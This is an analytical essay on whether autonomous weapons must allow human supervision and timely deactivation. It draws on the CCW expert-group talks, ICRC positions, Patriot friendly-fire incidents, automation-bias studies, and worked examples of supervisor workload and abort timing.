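# Human supervision and timely deactivation of autonomous weapons, and whether customary international law already requires them

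## What autonomous weapons are and where the demand for supervision and deactivation comes from

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and engage targets without anyone operating it, once a person has activated it. Engaging a target means applying force to it, whether by firing a gun or by flying into it and exploding. Official documents call these weapons autonomous weapon systems (AWS) or lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Armed forces have had some of them for years, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles, and are now developing others for wider use. Many states want a guarantee that a person can watch such a weapon while it operates, step in, and switch it off in time. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and helps to develop the law of war, wants the same guarantee. No treaty requires this for autonomous weapons as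 a class, and it is disputed whether unwritten international law already does.

### From the ship's gun to the drone

Many warships carry a rapid-firing gun as a last defence against missiles, which navies call a close-in weapon system. Once the crew switches the gun to automatic mode, its sensors measure the speed, heading and radar signature of whatever approaches. Its software compares these readings with a "target profile", a stored description of the kind of object the gun should hit. If the two match, the gun fires. Nobody aboard chose that particular missile or knew beforehand when it would come. A sailor normally watches and can break off the attack.

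The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2026) also counts as autonomous weapons the active protection systems that defend tanks, certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears, and even mines. Mines are a crude example, but they fit the definition because the person who lays one does not know who or what will set it off. The definition does not require artificial intelligence. In its earlier position paper, the ICRC (2021) described autonomous weapons as "weapons that fire themselves when triggered by an object or person" and offered a simple test, which is whether a person chooses the specific target.

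A remotely piloted drone passes that test. The pilot may be a continent away but sees a particular vehicle through the drone's camera, chooses it and sends the command to fire. Automating other functions does not bring a system within the ICRC's definition, which excludes aircraft that navigate by themselves, missiles that lock on to a target a person has already picked, and software that only recommends targets to an officer. The ICRC noted that many remote-controlled systems could already identify, track or select targets in 2021, so they would need only a software upgrade or a change of doctrine to strike on their own. Militaries have a strong reason to take that step because an enemy can jam the radio link a drone depends on. An autonomous weapon can keep attacking without a link, but it can also keep attacking when its own side wants it to stop.

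Some systems are borderline cases. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, which detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them. Elliot Winter's commentary for JURIST, *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, classifies it as an autonomous weapon. But if a gunner still has to choose the drone and pull the trigger, Bullfrog does not meet the definition in that mode.

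### The Geneva talks and the rule of consensus

States have argued about this mostly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, one of which bans lasers designed to blind. Its parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and later handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts, which consists of state delegations. In 2023 they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group was to write down what an agreement might contain and leave open whether the agreement would be a treaty, a political declaration or something else.

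The CCW takes its decisions by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no party objects. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported using the group's text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), up from the 42 that Brazil had spoken for a year earlier. That might have been enough to start negotiations under majority voting, but Russia and the United States, among others, opposed new binding instruments, as ThePrint reported in March 2026. Objections can also be procedural. At past CCW meetings, some states prevented debate by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure or by blocking observers from participating, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

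The expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Days later, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparatory meeting. The report's text is valuable evidence of what states believe because even the most reluctant governments had to accept it. Omissions are much weaker evidence, since a handful of delegations may have struck out something that most of the others wanted.

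### How wide the 2026 characterisation is

Paragraph 25 of the report comes closest to an agreed definition. The group characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The ship's gun in automatic mode fits this description if its fire can kill, but a drone whose pilot picks every target does not.

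Delegations were divided over how broadly to characterise autonomous weapons well before the final session. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* recorded that at the September 2025 session many of them wanted a broad characterisation and pointed out that including a weapon would not mean banning it. Delegations also disagreed about whether the characterisation should include the word "lethal". In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August for the final session, the ICRC called the draft characterisation workable and urged states not to narrow it.

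After the report came out, Aurel Sari argued in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, that the adopted wording covers more than some states may have intended. One of Sari's objections is to the phrase "operating together". The Chair's earlier drafts, such as the *Rolling text* of December 2025, referred to a "functionally integrated" combination, which Sari reads as covering only the parts a weapon needs in order to work. That wording would exclude a military weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. "Operating together" is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a second node may confirm it and a third may fire, and these roles can change from one engagement to the next, so nobody can say in advance exactly which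 pieces make up "the system".

Sari also objects to the phrase "capable of". Read literally, it might cover a component merely because the component could contribute to an autonomous attack, and states might then owe a legal review of equipment that is not a weapon. This reading seems too broad to me, because in the sentence the capability belongs to the combination as a whole, and a radar alone cannot engage anything.

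That reply does not resolve the worry about shifting networks. The worry matters for supervision because a duty to supervise a weapon, or to switch it off, assumes that someone can tell what is and isn't part of the weapon.

The Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had defended the new words on 31 August, before the group adopted the report, saying that they conveyed the same meaning as the old ones and avoided a term that delegations understood differently. Sari's post on EJIL: Talk! quotes that remark and disputes it. On the closing day the Chair also stated several understandings, which are recorded in an automatic, unofficial United Nations transcript. He called paragraph 25 a "working characterization" based on what a system can do. The group had considered wording based on a system's designed purpose or primary function but had not adopted it. He said that a weapon sent against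 a particular formation that personnel have themselves identified is attacking targets that people determined. He added that the characterisation still covers a system if personnel specify only a category of targets and the system works out which objects within it to strike. None of this is a legally binding definition, and two months later a research paper for the German parliament, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), found that none existed.

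### Three rules of the law of war, and who must apply them

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to rifles and artillery. Three of its rules come up repeatedly in this debate.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. A related rule bans attacks on fighters who have surrendered or can no longer fight because of their wounds.

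When a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality still forbids an attack if the attacker should expect the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

Precautions in attack put the other two rules into practice. Attackers must do what is feasible to spare civilians, for instance by checking what a target really is or choosing a weapon and a moment that put fewer people at risk.

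These legal duties fall on people and on the states or armed groups they fight for, not on weapons. Software may carry out technical tasks such as matching a radar signature, but in the ICRC's view the humans who plan, decide upon or execute an attack must determine whether it is lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgment.

A commander using an autonomous weapon makes that judgement when activating it, and the weapon may fire minutes or hours later at something the commander has never seen. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers borrow for transport and then return to civilian service. Its legal status changes, but it looks the same to a sensor. A person supervising the weapon might notice the change and call off the attack. A commander can also reduce the risk of such a mistake beforehand by using the weapon only for a short time, in a small area, or against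 objects such as warships that do not quickly become civilian objects. Supervision is therefore one safeguard among several, which matters to whether the law requires it in every case.

### Where the phrase comes from

The wording that states and campaigners now quote started with the ICRC. An early version appears in a working paper that the ICRC (2019) submitted to the expert group. Drawing on civilian experience with autonomous systems, the ICRC described "human-on-the-loop" supervision (a person monitors an autonomous system and can override it), intervention and the ability to deactivate as "absolute minimum requirements". The ICRC added that designers must make timely intervention possible.

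The now familiar wording on supervision and deactivation comes from the position the ICRC published on 12 May 2021. It proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on targets, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, along with requirements "to ensure effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation".

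The ICRC's 2021 position offers some support for the argument that a customary rule already exists. The ICRC reported that a human operator already supervised almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time and could intervene, so its proposal resembled what armed forces were already doing. But it presented the requirement as part of a set of new legally binding rules, having previously left open whether the limits should take the form of law, policy standards or shared practices. It wanted the new rules partly to clarify how existing law applies and partly to add to it. It did not say whether requiring supervision and deactivation would clarify the law or add to it, so the 2021 position alone does not prove that the duty already existed.

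The phrase reached a much wider audience in October 2023, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric repeated it almost word for word in a joint appeal, which the ICRC published as *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*. They included it among the restrictions they wanted for autonomous weapons that a treaty would not ban, and asked states to finish negotiating that treaty by 2026. They also conceded that without a specific agreement states "can hold different views about how these general rules apply".

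With the deadline close and no negotiations under way, the ICRC and the Secretary-General renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026. The text published by the ICRC urges states to begin treaty negotiations at once. Fortune (2026) noted that it does not call for a blanket ban. The text uses the broader language of the Geneva talks, "the human judgment and control required", in place of the earlier wording on supervision, intervention and deactivation. This probably does not reflect a change in the ICRC's own view, since the March 2026 version of its position paper keeps the earlier demand and adds self-destruction or self-neutralisation "where necessary". Neither the ICRC nor the Secretary-General is a state, however, so their appeals cannot create a legal duty by themselves.

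### Treaty, custom or policy

A state can be expected to keep its autonomous weapons under supervision for three reasons: a treaty, customary law or a policy commitment. A treaty binds the states that have joined it, on the terms they accepted, and the German parliament's researchers confirmed in November 2026 that no treaty regulating these weapons yet existed. Customary law arises from a general practice that states accept as law, and it binds every state except those that objected openly and consistently while the rule was forming. A policy commitment, such as a political declaration or a defence ministry directive, may change what soldiers do every day, but the government that made it can usually withdraw it without breaking international law. The difference is clearest for a state that opposes a treaty, which may still have to ensure timely deactivation if custom already requires it,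 but may field a weapon that nobody can switch off if the requirement is only policy and the weapon complies with the rest of the law. Governments are careful to maintain this distinction. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of the rules on attacks, said before the expert group adopted its report that it could join the consensus. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate added that joining did not mean accepting that the formulations reflected settled customary law, and asked for the statement to go on the record.

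## What effective human supervision would require

Supervising an autonomous weapon means watching it while it operates, with enough information, time and authority to intervene. Supervision is easily confused with setting limits, authorising attacks and reviewing them afterwards. For example, an officer might launch a loitering munition to hunt for air-defence radars, having programmed it to attack only that kind of radar, stay over one valley, fly for no more than 30 minutes and strike once. Those limits work even if nobody watches the munition after launch. If the munition finds a radar, sends back a picture and waits for permission, the officer is authorising the attack. If it will attack unless the officer calls it off, the officer is supervising. Studying the footage the next morning is a review, which may prevent another mistake but happens too late to stop the first.

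Authorisation and supervision differ most when the officer does nothing. If the officer falls asleep, a weapon that needs permission will not attack, but one that is only supervised can attack unchecked.

The difference also affects which weapons count as autonomous. On the ICRC's test, a munition that waits for a person to choose the specific target is not autonomous. But *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, argues that if the person merely rubber-stamps whatever the machine has calculated, the weapon may be an autonomous one "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. Adding an approval button is therefore not enough to show that a weapon is not autonomous.

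The same study sorts practical control measures into three groups. Users can restrict the weapon itself (its targets, range and operating time), control the environment (for instance by keeping civilians out of it), or interact with the weapon while it operates, which includes supervising it. Boulanin and colleagues expect most uses to need all three and warn that supervision is "not a panacea".

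### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe the human role by its relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses something, decides what to do and acts. A person in the loop decides whether to attack. A person on the loop watches the system decide and can override it. When the person is out of the loop, the system runs and no one can intervene.

The US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system can work in either of the first two ways. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the system, describes both in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the operator is in the loop, and Patriot will not fire until the operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the operator is on the loop, and Patriot fires unless the operator stops it. A single switch changes the mode, while the crew and their screens stay the same.

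The labels do not show how much the person can influence the system. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode is that it was close to all-or-none, with few points at which operators could steer the process short of halting it. The labels also do not distinguish between functions, although a person may fly a munition by remote control while its software picks the targets. And the label can change mid-mission, because an enemy who jams the radio link puts a supervisor out of the loop.

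Psychologists also use "out of the loop" to describe an operator who has lost track of what an automated system is doing and cannot catch up in time. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, a 2026 study of a supervisory task, traces this problem to automation turning active controllers into passive supervisors of machines that rarely fail. These supervisors seldom have to intervene, but it matters a great deal when they do. A soldier who is on the loop in the military sense can therefore still be out of the loop in this psychological sense.

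### Information, time, means and authority

A supervisor can prevent a wrongful attack only if they have information about the weapon, the target and the surroundings; time to use that information; a means of changing what the weapon does; and the authority to do so without waiting for someone else.

Researchers who study the oversight of AI in general have proposed similar lists. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes causal power, epistemic access (knowing what to do and when), self-control and fitting intentions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes authority, skill, willingness and awareness of the situation, and separately considers whether an intervention is feasible in the circumstances. Both lists cover the supervisor's state of mind as well as the equipment and orders an army can supply. A supervisor who is exhausted, or who does not want to be the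 one who stopped the attack, may fail even with the right equipment and orders.

Lack of information was the most obvious problem in the first of two friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the operators saw that symbol coming straight at them. An electronic query to the aircraft brought no reply because its identification equipment had a fault that the airmen did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode, which all coalition aircraft used. Its own communications equipment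 was still on its way from the United States, so it had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio.

The Patriot crew could watch a screen but had few ways to check what it showed. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That is more worrying than a finding of carelessness would have been, because it means that a crew following its procedures was not an effective check.

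The crew also had only about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Ministry of Defence thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A supervisor needs time to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and give the command, and the weapon then needs time to respond. Boulanin and colleagues point out that the delay between a user's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes.

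The second Patriot incident resulted from the way the system was controlled. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before the system fired. They kept it in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so that no interceptor could launch until someone made a launcher ready. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. As Hawley tells it, the tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, this was in effect an order to fire. An interceptor launched, switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

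The director had information (though it was wrong), some time and plenty of authority, but lacked a control that did what its user expected. Commanders had improvised a brake from a switch meant for something else, and the director released it because he or she either did not know or had forgotten the consequences. An army board later recommended a reprimand because the director had not terminated the engagement after launch. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and attributed it to hindsight bias.

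It is harder for outsiders to tell whether a supervisor has the authority to abort an attack. A sergeant might see a family walk into the target area but have to ask headquarters for permission to abort, then wait three minutes for an answer. The weapon formally has a supervisor, but the sergeant who sees the problem cannot act without approval from someone who does not see it.

Someone with the authority to stop an attack may also fail to use it. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American jets returning from a mission over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the navy's investigation found that a data link and the identification system had been failing for weeks and that the captain had "low situational awareness". A call of "Stop shooting at us" came over a voice circuit,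 yet for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire. In its summary, the U.S. Navy partly blames a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", which presumably means that people with doubts did not press them hard enough.

Nothing in the Air Force Times account suggests that the ship's missiles were selecting targets autonomously. A quicker order might not have saved the first jet, since both missiles were in the air within about a minute. The case is still relevant because an autonomous weapon would depend on similar people in a similar control room.

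### How well people watch and judge

People find it hard to watch for rare events, and they get worse at it the longer they watch. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people monitor a simulated radar display for infrequent signals. Their accuracy dropped markedly within the first 30 minutes, and later researchers have found the same decline many times, as *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* (2026) recounts. Experience does not seem to prevent it. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a 2025 commentary, cites research in which even highly trained lifeguards became significantly less vigilant within 10 minutes of continuous watching.

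Soldiers often start from a worse position because of fatigue or boredom. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) describes military operators who go to sea to collect sonar-style imagery of the sea floor and then search it for threats, so they may be tired before the search begins. After the 2003 incidents, the American general in charge of the Patriot school wrote of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" in an email that Hawley quotes.

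Better technology may make supervision worse. Boulanin and colleagues report that the more reliable operators believe a system to be, the less closely they monitor it. Patriot's history fits this finding. When the army introduced the system in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode. After Patriot fought Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991, the army was very pleased with it, and by Hawley's account this confidence turned into complacency. The army cut operator training and put less experienced people in the crews. In 2003, two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units were against friendly aircraft. Eleven engagements are too few to yield a meaningful error rate, but Hawley had warned of this kind of accident in a paper drafted in 1992.

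Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on automated systems "automation bias", and some recent experiments have measured it in military-style tasks. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet looked at ten aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile, based on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. In most rounds an AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answer.

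Horowitz and Kahn had already run the experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They found that over-reliance followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. For the new study, Kahn and colleagues selected 702 of the 9,000 participants, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 percent of trials, while cadets did so in 3.9 percent.

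These figures understate the problem because they include many trials in which the AI was right and nobody could have made that mistake. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the predicted rates were 18.2 percent for the public and 8.3 percent for the cadets. The groups barely differed in how often they failed to follow correct advice, which happened in about 45 percent of trials. The experiment cannot show whether people did this because they distrusted the AI or because they trusted their own judgment.

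*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reported much larger effects in simulated decisions about drone strikes. In the first experiment, 135 participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to identify it as enemy or civilian from memory. A humanoid robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time. Their initial answers were right in 72.1 percent of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8 percent when the robot disagreed, not much better than chance.

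A difference in design may explain why the effect was so much larger than at West Point, though the participants and machines also differed, so any explanation is partly a guess. In the easier West Point rounds, the cadets could see enough to work out the right answer themselves. Holbrook and colleagues deliberately took the evidence away, so participants had only a fading memory to weigh against a robot that sounded confident. Those who gave in had also been less sure of themselves to begin with. If the missing evidence explains the larger effect, giving supervisors a second source to check against, which the Tornado's attackers did not have, will help more than telling them to be sceptical.

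People don't always defer to machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of AI advice on ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often questioned the robot's moral understanding, and none of those it advised mentioned following it blindly. This is somewhat reassuring, but people may not notice or admit that they have deferred, and a moral dilemma invites more reflection than a radar contact. Too little trust in a system can also cause deaths. When the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

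In all three experiments, participants answered a question put to them, whereas a supervisor may have to notice, unprompted, that something has gone wrong. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure such errors of omission. Research on vigilance does cover unprompted detection, and its results are less encouraging than the cadets' scores.

### How many weapons one person can supervise

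So far the supervisor has had only one decision to make at a time. Suppose instead that twelve weapons each propose one engagement a minute and that each proposal takes 10 seconds to check. The supervisor's load is the checking time that arrives each minute, divided by the 60 seconds available:

load = (number of weapons × proposals per weapon per minute × seconds per check) ÷ 60

If twelve weapons each propose one target a minute and each proposal takes ten seconds to check, the supervisor has 120 seconds of checking to do every 60 seconds, a load of 2. After ten minutes, the supervisor has checked 60 of the 120 proposals and would need ten more minutes to clear the rest. If the weapons wait for approval, many targets will have moved before the answer comes. If they attack unless someone objects, about half the attacks go ahead unchecked, although the supervisor is still "on the loop".

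With six weapons, the load falls to 1, meaning that checking proposals takes all of the supervisor's time. This is still too much, because proposals will not arrive exactly 10 seconds apart. When two arrive at once, one has to wait, and a supervisor with no spare time can never catch up. With four weapons, checking takes 40 seconds of each minute, leaving 20 for monitoring the wider situation or answering the radio.

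An army could instead ask for faster checks. At 5 seconds each, checking twelve weapons would again take the full minute. But the West Point cadets had at least 7 seconds to compare three features of an aircraft, and judging whether there are civilians near a target is surely harder.

Adding people addresses the problem more directly, although it may take a lot of them. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula that Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke devised for robot crews, which calls for one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. Twelve weapons with one payload each would need 25 people. The formula appeared in a 2010 book, and software has since taken over much of the driving and navigation, so 25 is probably too high for a modern system. Even so, a single supervisor is far fewer than specialists once considered safe.

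More recent trials have used much smaller crews. *GURU* (2026) describes field studies from a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. One person could supervise 100 of them, but the measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. Directing a hundred robots is also a different task from judging a hundred proposed attacks. A supervisor can tell a whole group to search a district with one instruction, but whether an attack is lawful depends on the particular target and who is near it.

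The number of machines can also change suddenly, as some crash and others arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour. Compared with keeping the swarm the same size, adding two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight reduced it. Hunt and colleagues concede that software could spot a missing drone, so the results are weak evidence about harder judgements. They also note that the number of robots a person can manage varies too much with the task and the interface for any universal figure to be practical. A legal limit of, for example, six weapons per supervisor would therefore be too strict for some systems and far too lax for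 others. Requiring militaries to test their supervisors at the pace they would face in combat would make more sense.

### Fast attacks and jammed links

Some military tasks leave no time to check each engagement. Even Hawley, one of Patriot's sharpest critics, accepts that when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, a crew trying to approve every shot, or even watching each one too closely, could be overwhelmed. Jamming creates a different problem, because the supervisor may have plenty of time but no working link. *GURU* describes another DARPA programme in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials with communications offline. It is hard to see how the commander could have intervened while the link was down. A legal requirement to supervise every attack constantly would seem to rule out defences that save lives and weapons that armed forces want because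 they can work without a link.

The usual reply is that tighter limits before launch can make up for weaker supervision afterwards. Boulanin and colleagues take this view of a ship defending itself against many missiles, and would compensate with stricter controls on the weapon and its surroundings. They also advise preparing for jamming by narrowing the range of targets and including a fail-safe mechanism. Deciding what that mechanism should do when a link fails is part of the question of deactivation.

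The Tornado incident supports this reply. The battery's computer used very broad criteria, meant to cover many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. A narrower target profile might have saved the aircraft even if the same crew had the same training and only one minute to act.

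The loss of the F/A-18 supports this argument less. Interference created a track for a missile that did not exist, and even a narrow profile may let through a false signal that matches it. Keeping friendly aircraft out of the interceptor's path would have prevented the loss, but that is difficult in crowded airspace. Limits set in advance also cannot allow for a change that nobody foresaw, such as the return to civilian service of the borrowed bus in the ICRC's example.

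Landmines are the extreme case of relying on such limits. Nobody can supervise a mine once it is in the ground, so armies put up fences and warning signs instead. Boulanin and colleagues judge that these measures failed to protect civilians, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines. The case for replacing supervision with limits is much stronger for a ship's gun on the open sea that fires only at objects moving as fast as a missile, because few civilian objects resemble the target and the crew can warn ships and aircraft to stay away.

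Boulanin and colleagues make a similar distinction. In their view, weapons that attack objects might not need a supervisor in some narrow circumstances, if the other controls make the user certain enough that no protected person or object is at risk. For weapons that attack people, they think some human involvement during the operation is likely to be necessary in all circumstances, because a person can surrender or be wounded at any moment.

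Even in missile defence, a crew that cannot judge individual shots can decide when the threat justifies automatic mode, watch for an airliner straying into the area and end automatic mode when the attack is over. The crew could therefore meet a duty to supervise the weapon for as long as it is active, but not a duty to check every shot separately.

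## What timely deactivation would require

After a missile attack, a ship's crew can stop its gun from firing by itself by taking it out of automatic mode, and the gun is still on board. Deactivation is harder once a weapon has left its users. Someone must then reach it with a command, or its designers must have built in a mechanism that makes it harmless without one.

Deactivation therefore does not always depend on supervision. Boulanin and colleagues class deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms as controls on the weapon itself, not as forms of supervision. A munition whose battery dies after 30 minutes will stop even if its supervisor is not paying attention. Supervision also does not guarantee deactivation, because a supervisor who can watch the weapon on video may have no way to switch it off.

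### What a stopped weapon leaves behind

Suppose the loitering munition searching a valley for air-defence radars selects a civilian weather radar. If the supervisor aborts only that engagement, the munition remains armed and keeps searching. It may select the same radar on its next pass unless someone also changes its instructions.

The supervisor could recall the munition instead. If it returns, it leaves nothing in the valley. To return safely, it needs enough fuel, a way to navigate and a means of landing. The recall order must also suspend the search for targets so that the munition doesn't attack anything on the way. The launch crew must then recover an explosive device that was searching for a target a few minutes earlier.

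Deactivation by command ends the weapon's ability to attack. The gun on the ship simply stops firing, but the munition over the valley still has to come down somewhere with its warhead. The command must also do more than pause the weapon, because a single mistaken order could make a paused weapon fire, as happened with the Patriot launchers on standby in 2003. If several sensors can direct one launcher, switching off the sensor that produced the error may not stop the launcher from taking targets from the others.

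A weapon can also stop without any command. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), the CCW protocol on landmines, booby-traps and similar devices, defines three ways. A self-destruction mechanism automatically destroys the munition. A self-neutralisation mechanism automatically makes it inoperable but leaves it intact. Self-deactivation also leaves it intact, and happens when a component the munition needs, such as its battery, runs out permanently. Self-deactivation is a natural back-up to the other two because it does not depend on a mechanism working at the right moment.

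A munition that self-destructs leaves only fragments, but the explosion may injure people nearby. A neutralised or self-deactivated munition still contains its explosive. A farmer who finds one cannot tell from the outside whether it is safe, and an armed group may dig it up for the explosive. The protocol obliges the parties to a conflict to deal with all their minefields without delay after active hostilities end, and it does not exempt mines that have deactivated themselves. It also bans self-deactivating mines with an anti-handling device (a trap that goes off when someone tampers with the mine) designed so that it can still function after the mine has deactivated.

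The best way to stop a weapon depends on where it is. Over the open sea, self-destruction may be the best option. Over a town, self-destruction could cause the harm the supervisor wanted to prevent, so it would be better to steer the weapon to an empty field first, if there is time.

### How quickly the weapon has to stop

Deactivation is timely if it takes effect before the harm does. For a single attack, this gives a time budget:

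time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit + time to take effect < time left before harm

Suppose a family walks up to the target when the munition is 1,200 metres away and flying straight towards it at 60 metres per second. The munition will reach the target in 20 seconds. The supervisor needs 5 seconds to notice the family and 6 to decide. The command takes 1 second to arrive, and the munition takes another 4 to turn away far enough to miss. That adds up to 16 seconds, leaving a margin of 4 seconds.

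At 120 metres per second, only 10 seconds are left before impact, and the abort takes effect 6 seconds too late. Neither a faster link nor a more agile munition would help, because the supervisor needs 11 seconds just to notice and decide. To save the family, the army would have to spot people from farther away, simplify the decision or slow the munition on its final approach.

Multiplying the munition's speed by the total delay gives the distance from the target at which it becomes too late to react to something new. With a delay of 16 seconds, that is 960 metres at the lower speed and 1,920 metres at the higher one. If a child runs up to the target when the munition is 500 metres away, the supervisor cannot prevent the strike at either speed. Even under constant supervision, therefore, nobody can respond to a surprise in the last stretch of flight, and the weapon's users have to judge beforehand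 how likely one is. If the supervisor lacks the authority to deactivate the weapon and must wait three minutes for permission from headquarters, the delay rises to 196 seconds, during which the slower munition covers nearly 12 kilometres.

Average decision times can be misleading. If the supervisor usually decides in 6 seconds but takes more than 10 on one occasion in ten, one abort in ten will come too late, even though the average leaves a comfortable margin. An army that wants to show it can abort attacks in time should therefore measure its slow attempts, preferably with tired supervisors who are not expecting a problem.

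The time left to deactivate a weapon can also be unknown. If a ceasefire begins while the munition is still searching the valley, it has to be deactivated before its next attack, and nobody knows when that will be. The safe course is to end the search before the ceasefire starts. A buried landmine has to be deactivated before someone next steps on it, which might happen tomorrow or in twenty years. A legal requirement for "timely" deactivation therefore cannot set one fixed time limit for every weapon.

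### When the weapon loses contact

The command must also reach the weapon. An enemy can jam the link by drowning it out with radio noise, or spoof it by sending false signals that look genuine. The ICRC lists spoofing and hacking among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Heavy jamming can delay the command indefinitely, so even a supervisor who notices a problem and decides instantly may fail to deactivate the weapon in time.

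Once the weapon loses contact, it follows instructions stored before launch, but it must first detect the loss. A sensible design would have the control station send a regular signal and have the munition treat the link as lost after a set period of silence. That period adds to the delay. Suppose the signal stops when the munition is 1,200 metres from its target, and its instructions are to wait 10 seconds and then turn away, which takes another 4. At 60 metres per second, it turns away with 6 seconds to spare. At 120 metres per second, it hits the target before it can turn away. A 2-second wait would give it enough time, but then a hill or a brief burst of interference could end a lawful attack.

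The instruction is usually to stop, return or continue. A munition that stops may fall, with its warhead, in a place nobody chose. One that returns has to navigate, which is difficult if the enemy is also jamming or spoofing satellite navigation, and it may carry a live warhead back over friendly troops. If the munition continues, it completes its mission, but the supervisor can no longer prevent a mistake.

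Designers can combine these. For example, the munition might circle for a minute in case the link comes back, then fly to an empty area chosen in advance. It might also treat a target that a person has already confirmed differently from one it found by itself after losing contact. A person has at least looked at the confirmed target, though the scene may have changed since.

An engineer, a procurement office or the commander may have chosen what a weapon does by default when it loses its link. Setting a munition to continue without a link means deciding that its target profile and its limits on time and area are good enough by themselves. That may be reasonable over an empty stretch of sea. But a commander who launches the munition into a valley where the enemy is known to jam radios cannot blame a wrongful attack simply on the loss of the link, since it was foreseeable that nobody would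 be able to cancel or suspend the attack, as the law may require.

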